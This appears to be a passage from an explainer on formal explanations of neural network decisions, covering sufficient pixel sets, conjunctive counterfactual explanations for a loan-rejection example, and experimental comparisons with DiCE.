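Testing one masking value is fast enough for large networks. With ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the analysis took about six seconds per photo. Across three networks and three collections of photos, the sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4 percent of the image. The provable explanations that *FAME* found for a much smaller network contained more than half of the image, but a proof has to cover every allowed value of the remaining pixels, whereas the sufficient sets only had to work against a blank background.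 Even on that background, matching the network's original confidence took about 53 percent of the pixels.

### Changes that guarantee another decision

A person whose loan application fails usually wants to know what to change. Suppose the example network rejects an applicant with $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = 0$, which gives a sum of 5. Features $b$ and $d$ are contrastive singletons, so both belong to every explanation of the rejection. But naming these features is still poor advice, because raising $b$ to only 0.2 gives a sum of 5.4 and another rejection, and even raising it to 1 fails if $a$ drops to 0 in the meantime.

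The *conjunctive counterfactual explanations* of Ignatiev and colleagues fill in what is missing. Each consists of a set $C$ of features to change, an input $y$ that gives their new values, and a set $K$ of features to keep as they are. It must satisfy

$$\forall x \in X:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in C} x_i = y_i \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i \in K} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow N(x) \neq c.$$

The rejected applicant has two options:

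- Raise $b$ to 1 and keep $a$ at 1. The sum is then at least 6, whatever happens to $c$, $d$ and $e$.
- Raise $d$ to 1 and keep both $a$ and $c$ at 1. The sum is again at least 6, whatever happens to $b$ and $e$.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal sets of features to change are exactly the minimal contrastive sets, and that any witness for such a set can supply the new values. To find $K$, a program looks for a minimal explanation of the witness's own class. That explanation includes all of $C$, and its other features form $K$.

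Because $C$ is minimal, undoing any one of its changes loses the new class. Each changed feature is therefore a contrastive singleton for the new decision, so every explanation of that decision includes all of $C$. The program can skip testing those features and needs at most one query for each of the others.

The experiments covered 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles and small ReLU networks on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. The search always finished, taking 0.31 seconds on average for the networks. For both kinds of model, the median number of features to change was 1, so at least half of the predictions had a contrastive singleton. Singletons are evidently common outside image classification too.

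However, the guarantees for networks were narrow. On average, an explanation changed 2.1 features and kept 20.6 others fixed, which left 17 percent of the features free. In 22 percent of cases no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only the witness. Choosing new values further from the decision boundary raised the share of free features to 22 percent and cut the share of cases with no free features to 12 percent. For tree ensembles, 58 percent of the features were free.

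Most other tools return a single changed input without identifying which features must stay the same. DiCE, one of these tools, returned a valid input for every network prediction. In about 20 percent of cases it changed fewer features than the formal method, which finds a minimal set of changes but not always the smallest. When Ignatiev and colleagues computed a minimal explanation for each of DiCE's inputs to the networks, 9 percent of the explanations omitted at least one feature that DiCE had changed. An explanation can omit a changed feature only if the set of changes was not minimal, so in those cases at least one of DiCE's changes was unnecessary.
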